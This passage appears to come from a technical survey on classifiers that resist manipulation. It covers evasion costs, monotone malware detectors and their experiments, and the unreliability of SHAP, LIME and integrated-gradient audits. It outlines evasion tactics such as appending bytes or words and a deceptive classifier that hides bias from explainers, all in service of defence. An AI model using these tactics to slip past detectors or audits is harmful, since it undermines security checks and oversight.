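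Another simulation repeatedly retrained LASSO on people's latest behaviour. It performed almost as well as the cost-adjusted rule after about four rounds, then got worse. When predicting intelligence, it eventually did worse than LASSO without retraining. In an artificial example, the rule kept switching between a high and a low weight on the most manipulable feature, because each round of training used only the response to the previous rule. The PDF loop reduces this risk by keeping the attacks from every round.

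### Applying cost weights to evasion

The formula from Kenya does not carry over directly to a classifier with a threshold. In Kenya, each extra call earned a little more money, so a lower weight gave people less reason to change their behaviour. Someone trying to evade detection gains nothing until the score drops below the threshold, and then gains everything. To lower the score by d through a feature with weight w, the attacker must change that feature by d/w. With the same quadratic costs, this costs

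½c(d/w)².

Halving a feature's weight doubles the change the attacker has to make and quadruples the cost of making it. This still favours low weights on features that cost little to change, but the attacker will make the change whenever the gain exceeds the cost. The designer should choose weights by calculating the successful evasion that costs the attacker least, as in the phishing experiment, and should not assume that a small weight leads to a small change.

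Errors in the estimated costs also matter more with a threshold. Suppose every attacker stands to gain $100 from evasion, and a designer sets the threshold so that evasion costs an estimated $101. If the true cost is 2% lower, every attacker can profit. Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld (2024), in *One-Shot Strategic Classification Under Unknown Costs*, proved that for many kinds of cost, even a small error in the estimate can make a classifier useless in the worst case. They recommend specifying a range of possible costs and training for the worst one in that range.

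The evidence from Kenya is more reassuring about imprecise costs, although it concerns smooth payments. The researchers asked 171 people, mostly online workers, to guess how much others would change their behaviour for money. The costs implied by these guesses had a correlation of only 0.30 with the measured costs, but they were still useful, according to the 2026 online appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*. In simulations with the income rule disclosed, the error was $3.88 for LASSO, $3.64 for the rule based on guessed costs and $3.59 for the rule based on measured costs. For intelligence, the guesses made almost no difference. Rough cost estimates may be enough to avoid the most manipulable rules, but a designer who sets a threshold should leave a margin for error.

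### When the designer does not know which features will change

All three methods need some idea of which features the attacker can change. Mesterharm, Izmailov and colleagues assume only a limit on how many it can change (*Subspace Methods That Are Resistant to a Limited Number of Features Corrupted*, 2019). One of their methods divides the features into separate groups, trains a model on each, and takes a majority vote. With 900 features in nine groups of 100, an attacker who changes four features can affect at most four models. If the other five give the right label, the vote is still correct.

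The designer can estimate how many errors an attack could cause without running one. For each test item, the designer subtracts the votes for the leading wrong label from the votes for the right one. Each affected model can reduce this margin by at most 2, so if the attacker can affect c models, any item with a margin of 2c or less counts as a possible error. In a test with 25 models and 5,248 printed characters, the task was to tell whether a character was italic. The error rate was about 6% without an attack and at most 10% if an attacker could change any five features of each character.

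This guarantee covers any change to those features, however large, but it requires the small groups to predict well on their own. To tolerate twice as many altered features, each model must use about half as many features. A limit on the number of altered features is hard to justify for PDFs, where deleting one object can remove many features and an attacker can insert as many objects as they like. Putting features that change together in the same group would help, since one edit would then affect fewer models.

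## Classifiers that can be pushed in only one direction

An attacker can change almost every feature of a Windows program, but many of them in only one direction. Adding an imported function takes little effort because the program never has to call it, but removing a function that the malware uses means finding another way to do the same job. A designer can exploit this with a monotone classifier, whose suspicion score never falls when a feature value rises. If the attacker can only raise feature values, no change will lower the score.

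### Arranging features so that they only rise

Incer, Theodorides and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification*, went through the features of an existing Windows detector and asked in which direction an attacker could easily change each one. They had to redefine several features before they could use them:

| Original feature | What the attacker can do | Replacement |
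|---|---|---|
| Which packer (a tool that hides a program's contents) the program uses | Switch to another packer | Whether it uses any packer |
| Whether it imports a library at the start or while running | Swap one method for the other | Whether it imports the library at all |
| Whether a trusted company has signed it | Remove the signature, but not add one | Whether the signature is missing |

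For the last of these, they counted only well-known companies that had signed at least 100 harmless programs in the training data and no malicious ones. Counting every signature would not have worked, because anyone can create a new key and sign a program with it.

Incer and colleagues dropped features that an attacker can easily change in both directions, such as the IP addresses a program contacts and the metadata in its header. About 100,000 of the original 200,000 features remained. Some of these are less secure than others. The researchers acknowledge that an attacker could probably replace an imported library with other code, but they kept the feature because replacing it takes work and they aimed only to make evasion harder.

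### Why a detected file stays detected

Gimenez and colleagues state the guarantee for any threat model. Write P ≼ P′ if the attacker can turn program P into program P′ through some series of allowed changes. Let φ(P) be the program's list of feature values, f the classifier's score and τ the threshold. The guarantee needs two conditions:

- **One-way features.** If P ≼ P′, then φ(P) ≤ φ(P′), meaning that no feature is lower in P′ than in P.
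- **A monotone classifier.** If x ≤ x′, then f(x) ≤ f(x′).

The proof takes four steps:

1. Suppose the classifier flags P, so that f(φ(P)) ≥ τ, and the attacker turns P into P′.
2. Because the features are one-way, φ(P) ≤ φ(P′).
3. Because the classifier is monotone, f(φ(P)) ≤ f(φ(P′)).
4. The score of P was at least τ, so the score of P′ is too, and the classifier still flags it.

The attacker therefore cannot get a score lower than that of the unaltered file, no matter how many changes they make or how much they know about the classifier. The classifier has to be monotone only in the features the attacker can increase. Its score can depend in any way on features the attacker cannot change.

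Building a monotone classifier is fairly simple. A linear classifier is monotone if none of its weights are negative. Fleshman, Raff and colleagues (2018), in *Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks*, enforced this in linear classifiers and in each layer of a neural network by resetting every negative weight to zero after each training step. Incer and colleagues trained decision trees with a standard program that has monotonicity as an option.

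Gimenez and colleagues also prove a converse, that any robust detector can be rewritten as a monotone classifier on some transformed set of features. The simplest construction uses the detector's own label as the only feature, with 1 for "malicious" and 0 for "harmless". If the detector is robust, no allowed change can turn a 1 into a 0, and a classifier that flags every file with a 1 is monotone. Their proof uses the score instead of the label, which requires the slightly stronger assumption that no allowed change lowers the score at all, even to a value still above the threshold.

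So with the right features, monotone classifiers lose nothing in principle. But the converse does not help find those features, because the construction starts from a detector that is already robust. It also does not imply that a robust detector is monotone in its original features.

### Features that additions can lower

Many common features fail the first condition. The EMBER features, a standard set of several thousand measurements of Windows programs, include a histogram of the characters in a file's readable text. Suppose 100 of the text's 1,000 characters are the letter x. Even an attacker who cannot remove any of that text can add another 1,000 characters without an x. The share of x then falls from 10% to 5%, while the count stays at 100.

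The same problem affects averages, ratios and anything else that divides by a total the attacker can increase. Using counts instead of proportions often solves it, although a count can also fall if the attacker can replace the thing it counts.

Sometimes the failure is harder to spot. Fleshman and colleagues attacked MalConv, a neural network that reads raw bytes, by adding an unused section to 1,000 malicious files. The ordinary version missed 95.4% of the altered files. The version without negative weights should have missed none, but it missed 0.6%. MalConv pads short files to a fixed length, and malicious files in the training data tended to be shorter than harmless ones, so the network learned to treat padding as slightly suspicious. Adding bytes reduced the padding, an overlooked feature, and random bytes worked as well as carefully chosen ones. Fleshman and colleagues suggest fixing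 the padding's contribution at zero.

A designer can also apply the constraint to too little of the model. In *More Is Never Less*, Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026) tested an Android detector in which only the last layer of a neural network had non-negative weights. Adding content to an app could still lower the values going into that layer, and an attacker who knew the model evaded detection every time.

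### Learning from known attacks

Going through thousands of features by hand is slow, and a designer may overlook side effects like the padding. Gimenez and colleagues therefore also select features automatically, using examples of attacks. For each altered program they calculate a perturbation vector, the difference between its features after and before the attack:

δ = φ(T(P)) − φ(P),

where T is the attacker's change. Their simplest method keeps a feature only if its entry is never negative in any of the collected vectors.

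This can discard useful information. In one of their examples, the attacker can replace calls to CreateFile with calls to an equivalent function, CreateFileEx. The table includes a second attack for comparison.

| Attack | Change in CreateFile calls | Change in CreateFileEx calls | Change in number of sections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace one call | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| Add a section | 0 | 0 | +1 |

Selection by perturbation vectors removes the count of CreateFile calls from the feature set because the first attack lowers it. But the attack doesn't change the sum of the CreateFile and CreateFileEx counts. A program with five CreateFile calls and two CreateFileEx calls has a total of seven, and the total is still seven if the attacker replaces all five CreateFile calls with CreateFileEx calls.

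ERDALT, the team's second method, looks for such combinations during training. It places a linear layer L between the original features and a monotone neural network. Each output of L is a weighted sum of features, with no constant added, and training penalises any output that is negative for a known perturbation vector. In the example, a weighted sum incurs no penalty if CreateFileEx has at least as much weight as CreateFile. Weights of 1 on both give a change of 0, but a weight of 2 on CreateFile and 1 on CreateFileEx gives −1. A further penalty keeps each output close to a single original feature.

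This is the same idea as merging "money" and "cash" in a spam filter, except that ERDALT infers the substitutes from attacks instead of needing a list.

If the outputs are non-negative for every vector, robustness follows. Suppose the attacker makes n changes, with perturbation vectors δ₁ to δₙ. Because L is linear,

L(φ(P′)) = L(φ(P)) + L(δ₁) + … + L(δₙ).

None of the added terms is negative, so the outputs of L cannot decrease. The network above L is monotone, so the earlier proof applies.

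The argument depends on there being finitely many perturbation vectors and on training having included all of them. This is plausible when an attacker replaces one call with another, because that changes the counts in the same way in every program. The assumption fails when the features are proportions, because adding the same text changes a short file's histogram far more than a long one's. A penalty also discourages negative outputs without ruling them out, so a designer should check after training that none remain. Gimenez and colleagues describe ERDALT as "empirically robust" and do not claim it is certified.

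### The Windows experiment

To test these ideas, the team used an existing dataset of 67,000 malicious Windows programs from 670 families, along with 16,611 harmless programs from Windows installations and online software repositories. They trained on 120 of the families and tested on the other 550, a sensible precaution because files from the same family can be very similar.

They compared the EMBER features with 40 features they chose by hand. These included signs of tampering, such as a removed signature, and quantities that are hard to reduce without the source code, such as the number of sections and imported functions.

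For each detector, they took 200 malicious files that it had correctly flagged and ran eight attacks on them, with 60 seconds for each attack. The attacks kept the programs working and used only the detector's output. In the tables, robustness is the share of files that none of the attacks got past the detector. (The paper's wording defines it the other way round, but its results make sense only in this direction.)

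| Model | AUC, EMBER | Robustness, EMBER | AUC, 40 features | Robustness, 40 features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 88.6% | 0% | 83.7% | 93.5% |
| Random forest | 96.2% | 81.0% | 94.6% | 98.5% |
| Gradient-boosted trees | 97.5% | 75.0% | 92.3% | 99.0% |
| Monotone gradient-boosted trees | 92.7% | 73.5% | 76.2% | 100% |
| Neural network | 91.6% | 82.0% | 89.9% | 100% |
| Monotone neural network | 87.4% | 71.5% | 69.0% | 100% |

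Changing the features made far more difference than changing the model. The robustness of nearest neighbours, which labels a file by the most similar files in the training data, rose from zero to 93.5%. The random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees, gained 17.5 percentage points of robustness and lost only 1.6 points of AUC. Gimenez and colleagues consider this the best compromise in the table.

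Monotonicity added little measurable protection against these attacks. On the 40 features, the ordinary neural network also reached 100%, and the attacks evaded the ordinary boosted trees on only two of the 200 files. Yet the constraint lowered AUC by 16 points for the trees and 21 for the network. Its benefit is protection against untested attacks, as long as they only raise the features.

On EMBER, where many features can fall, the constraint didn't help. The monotone network's robustness was 71.5%, against 82.0% for the ordinary one, a difference of 21 files that is probably too large to be chance. This is probably because a monotone classifier has to treat lower values as less suspicious or ignore them, so an attacker can make a file look less suspicious by lowering its features. For the boosted trees the difference was three files, which could easily be chance.

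The team then tested several defences on the EMBER features, giving each the same 1,033 examples of altered malware. One defence was adversarial training, which adds the altered files to the training data with the label "malicious".

| Defence | Model | AUC | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection by perturbation vectors | Random forest | 95.2% | 100% |
| Selection by perturbation vectors | Gradient-boosted trees | 93.8% | 100% |
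| Selection by perturbation vectors | Monotone gradient-boosted trees | 86.7% | 100% |
| Adversarial training | Random forest | 97.6% | About 95% |
| ERDALT | Neural network | 93.0% | 96.0% |
| ERDALT and adversarial training | Neural network | 85.5% | 100% |

Adversarial training gave the best detection, and ERDALT was about equally robust but had a lower AUC. The comparison is a little unfair to ERDALT, because neural networks did worse than trees on this data even without a defence. ERDALT was more robust than the undefended network and had a higher AUC.

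The simplest method, a random forest with automatically selected features, had a higher AUC than a random forest with the 40 features chosen by hand, and no attack succeeded against it. However, the proof does not cover this forest, because raising a feature's value can still lower the forest's score. Among the models in the table that use selected features, the proof covers only the monotone trees, and their AUC was 8.5 points lower than the forest's.

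Gimenez and colleagues also tested ERDALT's two parts separately. The linear layer alone raised the network's robustness from 82.0% to 91.0%, and its AUC from 91.6% to 94.3%. Monotonicity alone reduced both. Using both parts together raised robustness to 96.0%. This fits the theory, in which a monotone classifier is useful only with one-way features.

ERDALT also used many more features. In one EMBER category, selection by perturbation vectors kept none of the features, while ERDALT kept 84.9%. Gimenez and colleagues say it did this by combining fragile byte and text features into sturdier ones. Byte and text features are the ones an attack is most likely to affect differently from file to file, so they may also be why some attacks still succeeded.

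### What eight attacks can show

The experiment is strong evidence against nearest neighbours on EMBER, because a successful attack proves that a detector is vulnerable. Failed attacks are much weaker evidence that a detector is secure. Even if none of 200 files gets through, the true evasion rate for the same attacks and similar files could be as high as about 1.5%. Some of the attacks might also have succeeded with more than 60 seconds.

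A larger problem is that the altered files used for training and the attacks used for testing seem to have come from the same software package. Selection by perturbation vectors removes every feature that the known attacks lowered, so it should do well when tested on the same attacks. The 100% result is weak evidence of how it would do against a new method, such as rebuilding the malware from source code with fewer imports. A fairer test would keep some types of attack out of training and use them only in the final evaluation.

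The proof for monotone classifiers covers even attacks that nobody has thought of, but only if they don't lower any feature. The designer therefore still has to find out whether a change can lower a feature, and the eight attacks help with that only for the changes they make.

### The cost in detection

A monotone classifier cannot treat anything an attacker can add to a file as a sign that the file is harmless. Microsoft describes such models as looking only for malicious features. This restriction lowers detection most when malware differs from harmless software mainly in the features it lacks. If a harmless file's value for every feature is at least as high as a malicious file's, the classifier cannot flag the malicious file without also flagging the harmless one.

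Fleshman and colleagues measured the loss of accuracy on malware and spam. Removing the negative weights reduced MalConv's accuracy from 94.1% to 89.4%, mostly because it missed more malware. The same change reduced a spam filter's accuracy from 96.5% to 82.6% on a collection of emails from 2006. But adding just seven well-chosen words to each spam message always evaded the ordinary filter, while no added words could evade the filter without negative weights.

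Incer and colleagues trained their detector on files that the scanning service VirusTotal had examined before a certain date and tested it on files from just afterwards, which is closer to real use than a random split. Averaged over five dates, it caught 61.9% of malware at a false alarm rate of 1%, while an ordinary classifier with all the features caught 74.6%. The team calls the gap of about 13 percentage points the cost of security, although it reflects both monotonicity and the removal of half the features.

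They found a way to avoid most of this cost when nobody is attacking. A combined detector flags a file if either the ordinary or the monotone classifier does. Each needs a stricter threshold, because the false alarms of both count. These are the results for November 2013:

| Detector | False alarms | Detection without evasion | Detection the attacker cannot reduce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.9% | 74% | None |
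| Monotone | 1.1% | 62% | 62% |
| Combined | 1.1% | 73% | 56% |

The combined detector catches nearly as much ordinary malware as the ordinary classifier, and an attacker limited to the allowed changes cannot push its detection rate below 56%. This is a good tradeoff for a designer who expects most attackers to be careless and a few to be skilled.

The guarantee applies only to altered versions of files that the classifier already detects, so new malware can still escape detection. The monotone classifier trained on data up to March 2013 caught 57% of malware at that time but 44% in June 2014, and its false alarm rate rose from 1.0% to 4.6%. Like the ordinary classifier, it needed regular retraining.

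*Monotonic models for real-time dynamic malware detection* also applies the idea to running programs. Each new line in the log of a program's behaviour can only raise its score, so a program that has already done something suspicious cannot lower its score by behaving well afterwards.

### A cheaper monotone detector

Herzog and colleagues reduced the drawback by changing how the classifier combines features. Many Android detectors use a list of text strings from an app, such as the permissions it requests and the functions it calls. A linear classifier adds up a contribution from each string, and a neural network does much the same in its first layer, so harmless strings can cancel out malicious ones.

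Their detector, MalSets, takes a maximum instead of a sum. A text encoder turns each string s into a list of numbers, and a neural network converts that list into 200 values, φ₁(s) to φ₂₀₀(s). For an app with the set of strings S, the detector keeps the largest of each value:

rⱼ(S) = the maximum of φⱼ(s) over all s in S.

Adding strings can raise a maximum but never lower it. The final score is a weighted sum of the 200 maxima with no negative weights, so adding strings cannot lower the score either. Only this last step needs the constraint on weights, so the network that processes each string can use negative ones.

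The team tested MalSets on 224,965 apps from Google's app store. They trained it on apps from 2021, updated it every month with 400 newly labelled apps, and measured its performance from July 2022 to December 2024. Five simulated attackers could add up to 100 pieces of code from harmless apps to each malicious app. The strongest attacker, which knew the model completely, evaded ten of the eleven published detectors that lacked the monotone constraint at least 95.7% of the time.

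No attack evaded any of the monotone detectors. The table compares their F1 scores on unaltered apps. F1 combines precision and recall, and a perfect detector scores 100.

| Type of detector | F1, ordinary version | F1, monotone version |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 30.5 | 23.6 |
| Gradient-boosted trees | 38.1 | 23.9 |
| Neural network | 37.5 | 13.1 |
| Maximum over strings (MalSets) | 48.1 | 38.4 |

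The comparison is uneven because the published detectors in the first three rows used only 10,000 selected strings, while MalSets used every string. When limited to the same 10,000 strings, the monotone version of MalSets scored 35.0, still well above the other monotone detectors.

The extra strings help distinguish malware from similar-looking harmless apps. Herzog and colleagues found that when the detector used 10,000 strings, 32% of malicious apps had all their visible features contained in a harmless app. That fell to 3% when the detector used every string. The constraint still reduced MalSets' F1 by a fifth, but MalSets matched the ordinary boosted trees, which an attacker could evade completely.

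### When the attacker can also remove things

All of these detectors depend on the attacker being unable to remove or hide the features the classifier looks for. Herzog and colleagues acknowledge that attackers can remove or hide features in Android apps but exclude this from their threat model. *DroidBreaker* shows that the assumption is too optimistic, because its attacks hide an app's existing function calls, permissions and web addresses and usually keep the app working.

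*On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers* (2019) compared monotone classifiers with others trained to withstand both insertions and deletions. It measured the share of 3,461 malicious PDFs for which a proof ruled out evasion by a given type of change. The monotone classifiers did better against insertions, but the others had strong results for both types of change and held up better against attackers who could edit the files without these restrictions. A designer who expects attackers to delete content should therefore include deletions in training, even if that weakens the guarantee against insertions.

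## Measuring reliance with feature attributions

A designer who has trained a classifier to depend on features the attacker cannot change still has to check that it does. With a linear classifier, the designer can read this directly from the weights. A neural network or a large collection of decision trees has no single weight for each feature, and the effect of one feature can depend on the values of the others. Feature attribution methods are meant to measure reliance in such models by dividing each prediction among the features. An auditor can then add up the shares assigned to the features an attacker cannot change.

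Measuring reliance with feature attributions is quick, but the result depends heavily on how the attribution method treats correlated features. Even a correct result can be a poor guide to how hard the classifier is to evade.

### Carrying out the audit

The auditor starts with malicious items that the classifier detects, since an attacker has no reason to alter the ones it misses. For each item, the auditor computes an attribution φᵢ for every feature i and then the share of the non-manipulable features:

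share = (sum of |φᵢ| over the non-manipulable features) / (sum of |φᵢ| over all features).

The auditor should report this share for individual items as well as on average. Suppose the share is 95% for 80 of 100 detected files and 5% for the other 20. The average is 77%, which looks reassuring, but an attacker can write malware that resembles those 20 files.

Taking absolute values hides the direction of each feature's effect. If a manipulable feature has an attribution of +0.6 and a fixed one has −0.4, the fixed feature's share is 40%, even though it made the item look more harmless and the detection came entirely from the manipulable feature. The fixed feature's share of the positive attributions alone, which is zero in this case, is therefore also worth reporting.

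### How the methods divide a prediction

SHAP is one of the most widely used methods, according to Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025), in *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*. It is based on the Shapley value, a formula from game theory for dividing a group's earnings among its members. For a classifier with n features, the attribution of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S with i added) − v(S)].

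The sum covers every set S of features that does not include i, |S| is the number of features in S, and v(S) is the expected score when only the features in S are known. In other words, the features are revealed one at a time, and φᵢ is the average change in the expected score when i is revealed, over all possible orders. The attributions add up to the difference between the item's score and the average score. With two features, the formula is

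φₐ = ½ [v(a) − v(nothing)] + ½ [v(a and b) − v(b)].

Thirty features can be combined into more than a billion sets, so software usually works from a sample of those sets or uses shortcuts for particular types of model.

LIME takes a different approach. It makes many altered copies of the item, records the classifier's score for each, and fits a simple linear model to those scores, giving more weight to copies that are close to the original. The coefficients of the linear model are the attributions. Integrated gradients, a method for neural networks and other models with smooth scores, moves in a straight line from a reference input x′ to the item x and adds up the effect of each feature along the way:

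φᵢ = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ dt, with the derivative taken at x′ + t(x − x′).

The choice of reference affects a feature's share even for a linear classifier. For the earlier score 3a + b + c and an item with all three features equal to 1, integrated gradients with a reference of zero gives attributions of 3, 1 and 1, so the fixed feature a has a share of 60%. SHAP usually compares the item with the average of some background data. If a averages 0.5 and the other two average 0.1, the attributions are 1.5, 0.9 and 0.9, and a's share is 45%. The classifier is the same in both cases, so a share means little unless the auditor also reports the reference.

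### A fixed feature that duplicates a manipulable one

To calculate v(S), the auditor has to decide what to assume about the features outside S. This choice can determine the outcome of the audit.

Suppose a and b are always equal in the data, and both are 1 in half the items and 0 in the rest. The attacker can change b but not a. The model's score is b, and it flags an item when the score is 1. The table shows the expected scores for a malicious item with a = b = 1.

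| Features known | Missing features filled in from the correlation | Missing features varied independently |
|---|---|---|
| None | ½ | ½ |
| a | 1 | ½ |
| b | 1 | 1 |
| a and b | 1 | 1 |

In the middle column, knowing a reveals b, so a appears informative. Its attribution is ½ × (1 − ½) + ½ × (1 − 1) = ¼, and b's is also ¼. These are conditional Shapley values. In the last column, learning a never changes the expected score, so a gets 0 and b gets ½. These are interventional values, because they describe what happens when someone sets one feature and leaves the others alone.

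An auditor using conditional values would report that half of the model's reliance is on a feature the attacker cannot change, but the attacker can lower the score from 1 to 0 by changing b alone.

*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) uses the same example to argue for interventional values. The problem also arises when the copy is imperfect. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) describes a version in which the unused feature matches the used one with probability p. For an item with a = b = 1, the unused feature's conditional share is then p − ½, or 40% when p = 0.9.

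More copies make the error worse. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) points out that conditional values can spread credit over any number of features. If the data contained nine fixed copies of b, each of the ten features would get a tenth of the credit, and the audit would show 90% reliance on fixed features even though the model uses none of them.

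Researchers disagree about whether interventional or conditional values are better in general. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that Aas, Jullum and Løland preferred conditional values for managing risk, because interventional ones depend on the model's behaviour at inputs that real data never contains. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) argues that the choice depends on whether the attributions should describe the model or the data. For an evasion audit they should describe the model, so interventional values are the better choice, because an attacker who changes b breaks the correlation that conditional values rely on.

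An auditor cannot tell from the software's name whether it computes conditional or interventional values. SHAP was originally justified using conditional values, but it approximated them by treating the features as independent, which produces interventional ones. Janzing and colleagues note that SHAP's method for decision trees has also changed from one kind to the other. An auditor can find out which kind the software computes by running it on a small model like the one above.

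Correlation causes a further problem when the designer retrains the classifier. If a and b carry the same information, two training runs may produce equally accurate models, one using a and the other using b. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of such features can be faithful, stable and complete at once. To describe both models correctly, the ranking has to change from one to the other. A good audit result therefore applies only to the audited model, and the designer should repeat the audit after every retraining.

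### Explanations built to deceive

Interventional values can also depend on how the model behaves on inputs the attacker cannot produce. In the duplicate-feature example, varying the features independently produces inputs with a = 1 and b = 0, and others with a = 0 and b = 1, neither of which occurs in the data. The attacker creates the first kind by changing b, so the audit should include it. The attacker cannot produce the second kind from a malicious item, but the model's behaviour on it affects the attributions just as much.

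Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, showed that someone can exploit such artificial inputs to hide what a model does. Their deceptive classifier has three parts: a biased model f, a harmless-looking model ψ, and a detector that tells real inputs from the altered ones that LIME and SHAP generate. The overall classifier is

e(x) = f(x) if x looks real, and ψ(x) otherwise.

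Slack and colleagues tested this on records of 6,172 criminal defendants, 1,994 communities and 1,000 loan applicants. The biased models based their decisions only on race or gender. The researchers built the detector by training 100 decision trees on real records and altered copies. They report that standard versions of LIME and SHAP did not identify race or gender as important for any of the test items.

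The seller of a malware detector could do something similar, using b for files that look real and a for the rest. An auditor would see reliance on the fixed feature a, but an attacker could escape detection by changing b, as long as the altered file still looked real. An auditor who trained the model or can inspect its code has less reason to worry about deliberate deception. But even an honestly trained model can behave unpredictably on inputs unlike its training data, which can distort the attributions.

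*Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* proposes calculating Shapley values from realistic inputs only. This makes the method harder to manipulate, but it can also exclude the altered files that matter most. If the data contains no item with a = 1 and b = 0, a rule that excludes unfamiliar inputs will also exclude the attack.

### When the model needs both features

Even an accurate attribution can mislead when features interact. In the next table, the attacker can again change only b. The item has a = b = 1, and the reference input has a = b = 0.

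| Score | Attribution of a | Attribution of b | Score after the attacker sets b to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ab (1 only if both are present) | ½ | ½ | 0 |
| a + b − ab (1 if either is present) | ½ | ½ | 1 |
| b(2a − 1) | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The model in the first row flags an item only if a and b are both present. The fixed feature, a, gets half the credit, yet an attacker can evade detection by removing b. The model in the second row flags an item if either feature is present, so an item with both is still flagged after b is removed. The two models have identical attributions because a and b are interchangeable in each, and any method that treats interchangeable features alike must split the credit equally.

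In the third row, b raises the score by 1 when a is present and lowers it by 1 when a is absent. The Shapley formula averages these two effects, so they cancel out. The audit therefore shows 100% reliance on the fixed feature, even though removing b lowers the score from 1 to 0. Only b's effect when a is present matters for evasion, because the attacker cannot remove a. Integrated gradients gives the same attributions as the Shapley formula for all three models.

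The third model illustrates a general result by Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. They studied methods, including SHAP and integrated gradients, whose attributions add up to the difference between the item's score and the reference's score, and which treat each feature separately when features do not interact. They proved that, for model types as flexible as ordinary neural networks, no test based only on these attributions is guaranteed to beat random guessing at determining whether the score is sensitive to a feature near a given item. The proof starts with a model that has any chosen behaviour near the item, then changes the model's behaviour farther away to give the attribution any desired value.

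This is a worst-case result, and it does not apply to linear models. But the problem also appeared in Bilodeau and colleagues' experiments with small neural networks on five standard tabular datasets and image classifiers on three image datasets. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every case. Simpler methods that use only inputs near the item, including LIME, sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but there was no way to know in advance when they would.

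An audit of unaltered items can also overlook features that the attacker could add. Suppose the score is 3a − 2b − 2c, the threshold is 2, and a malicious app has a = 1 and b = c = 0. With a reference of zero, the fixed feature a gets all the credit because b and c are absent. But if the attacker adds b, the score falls from 3 to 1, so the app evades detection.

### Keeping the calculation to valid network traffic

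*Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection* (El-Mahmoud, Rivas and colleagues, 2026) uses explicit rules to address the problem of artificial inputs. For example, the largest packet in a connection cannot be smaller than the average, and a connection that does not use TCP cannot have TCP flags. Ordinary LIME and SHAP often break such rules when they alter a record.

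If an attribution method uses only inputs that obey the rules, then two models that respond identically to all such inputs get identical attributions. This can be proved by running the method on both models with the same random choices. The first input is the same for both, so their responses are the same, which makes the next input the same, and so on until the end. If the method uses derivatives, the models' scores and derivatives must both match.

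This means nobody can change the attributions by giving a model special behaviour for impossible traffic. But a deceptive model could still behave differently on artificial records that obey every rule but never occur in practice. The theorem also does not show that the attributions are correct, since all three models in the table above could keep their misleading attributions if every combination of a and b were valid.

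The team compared ordinary and protocol-aware methods on four collections of network traffic, using a neural network, a random forest and boosted trees. The protocol-aware version of LIME draws values from real records, then repairs anything that breaks a rule. The table shows how much the top features overlapped when the team ran LIME repeatedly on the same items, where 1 means they were always the same.

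| Data | Settings | Ordinary LIME, mean overlap | Protocol-aware LIME, mean overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNSW-NB15 and CSE-CIC-IDS2018 | 6 | 1.00 | 0.575 |
| NSL-KDD and CIC-IDS-2017 | 6 | 0.31 | 0.58 |

El-Mahmoud and colleagues emphasise the first row, where apparently perfect repeatability fell to 0.575. Getting the same answer every time therefore does not prove that an explanation is reliable. But repeatability rose with the protocol-aware version in the other six settings. That version was about equally unstable in all seven, so an auditor who uses it should average many runs.

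The researchers also measured faithfulness by replacing highly ranked features with their average values and checking whether larger attributions went with larger drops in the score. Switching from ordinary to protocol-aware LIME changed the sign of this correlation in 5 of the 12 settings. For the neural network on CSE-CIC-IDS2018, for example, it went from 0.49 to −0.30. A negative value means the features with the largest attributions tended to affect the score least. It is hard to say which version is right, because replacing a feature with its average can itself break the protocol rules.

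Different methods also gave different results for the same model. For the neural network on NSL-KDD, the feature rankings from LIME and SHAP had a correlation of −0.137. Two auditors could therefore report quite different shares for the fixed features only because they used different methods.

### How encoding changes the shares

Hwang and colleagues kept a model fixed, changed only the form of the data, and found that SHAP also depends on how the auditor represents the features. For one person in a US income dataset, age was the most important feature, with an attribution of 0.99. When the researchers grouped ages into 12 equal intervals and used the median age in each, the attribution fell to 0.37 and age dropped to fifth place. In some cases, such a change moved age by as many as 20 places in the ranking.

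The same step could make a malware detector appear to rely less on file size or any other quantity an attacker can change. The auditor should therefore run the attribution method on exactly the inputs the classifier receives in deployment.

Many classifiers represent a categorical feature with several yes-or-no columns, such as one for each network protocol. Hwang and colleagues add up the attributions of these columns to get the total for the original feature. An auditor has to do this before taking absolute values. If three protocol columns have attributions of 0.3, −0.2 and −0.1, their sum is zero, but their absolute values add up to 0.6. Taking absolute values first could make the protocol look like one of the classifier's main features.

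Calculating Shapley values for only two groups, the fixed features and the manipulable ones, reduces these problems. This takes only four expected scores per item, and the result does not depend on how many columns or copies each group contains. In the example with nine fixed copies of b, grouping would lower the fixed features' conditional share from 90% to 50%. The correct share is zero, so interventional values are still needed.

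### Do attributions predict robustness?

An audit could still be useful if classifiers with better attributions were harder to evade in practice. Melis, Scalas and colleagues tested a related idea in *Do Gradient-based Explanations Tell Anything About Adversarial Robustness to Android Malware?* (2020). They applied the evenness measure, described earlier for weights, to the attributions for each app. Their simulated attacker knew the classifier and could add features to an app but not remove any.

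The next table shows the correlation between an app's evenness, calculated from integrated gradients, and how well the classifier withstood attacks on that app. The Drebin apps date from 2010 to 2012 and the Tesseract apps from 2014 to 2016.

| Classifier | Drebin apps | Tesseract apps |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.63 | 0.40 |
| Ridge regression | 0.47 | 0.18 |
| Linear SVM | 0.62 | 0.46 |
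| Linear SVM with capped weights | 0.77 | 0.61 |
| Non-linear SVM | 0.89 | 0.88 |

Most of these correlations are substantial, although the 0.18 could be due to chance. They are weaker on the newer apps for every classifier, but only slightly for the non-linear SVM. Using the plain gradient instead of integrated gradients did not work. For the non-linear SVM on the Tesseract apps, it gave a correlation of −0.78, so the apps with the most even gradients were the easiest to disguise.

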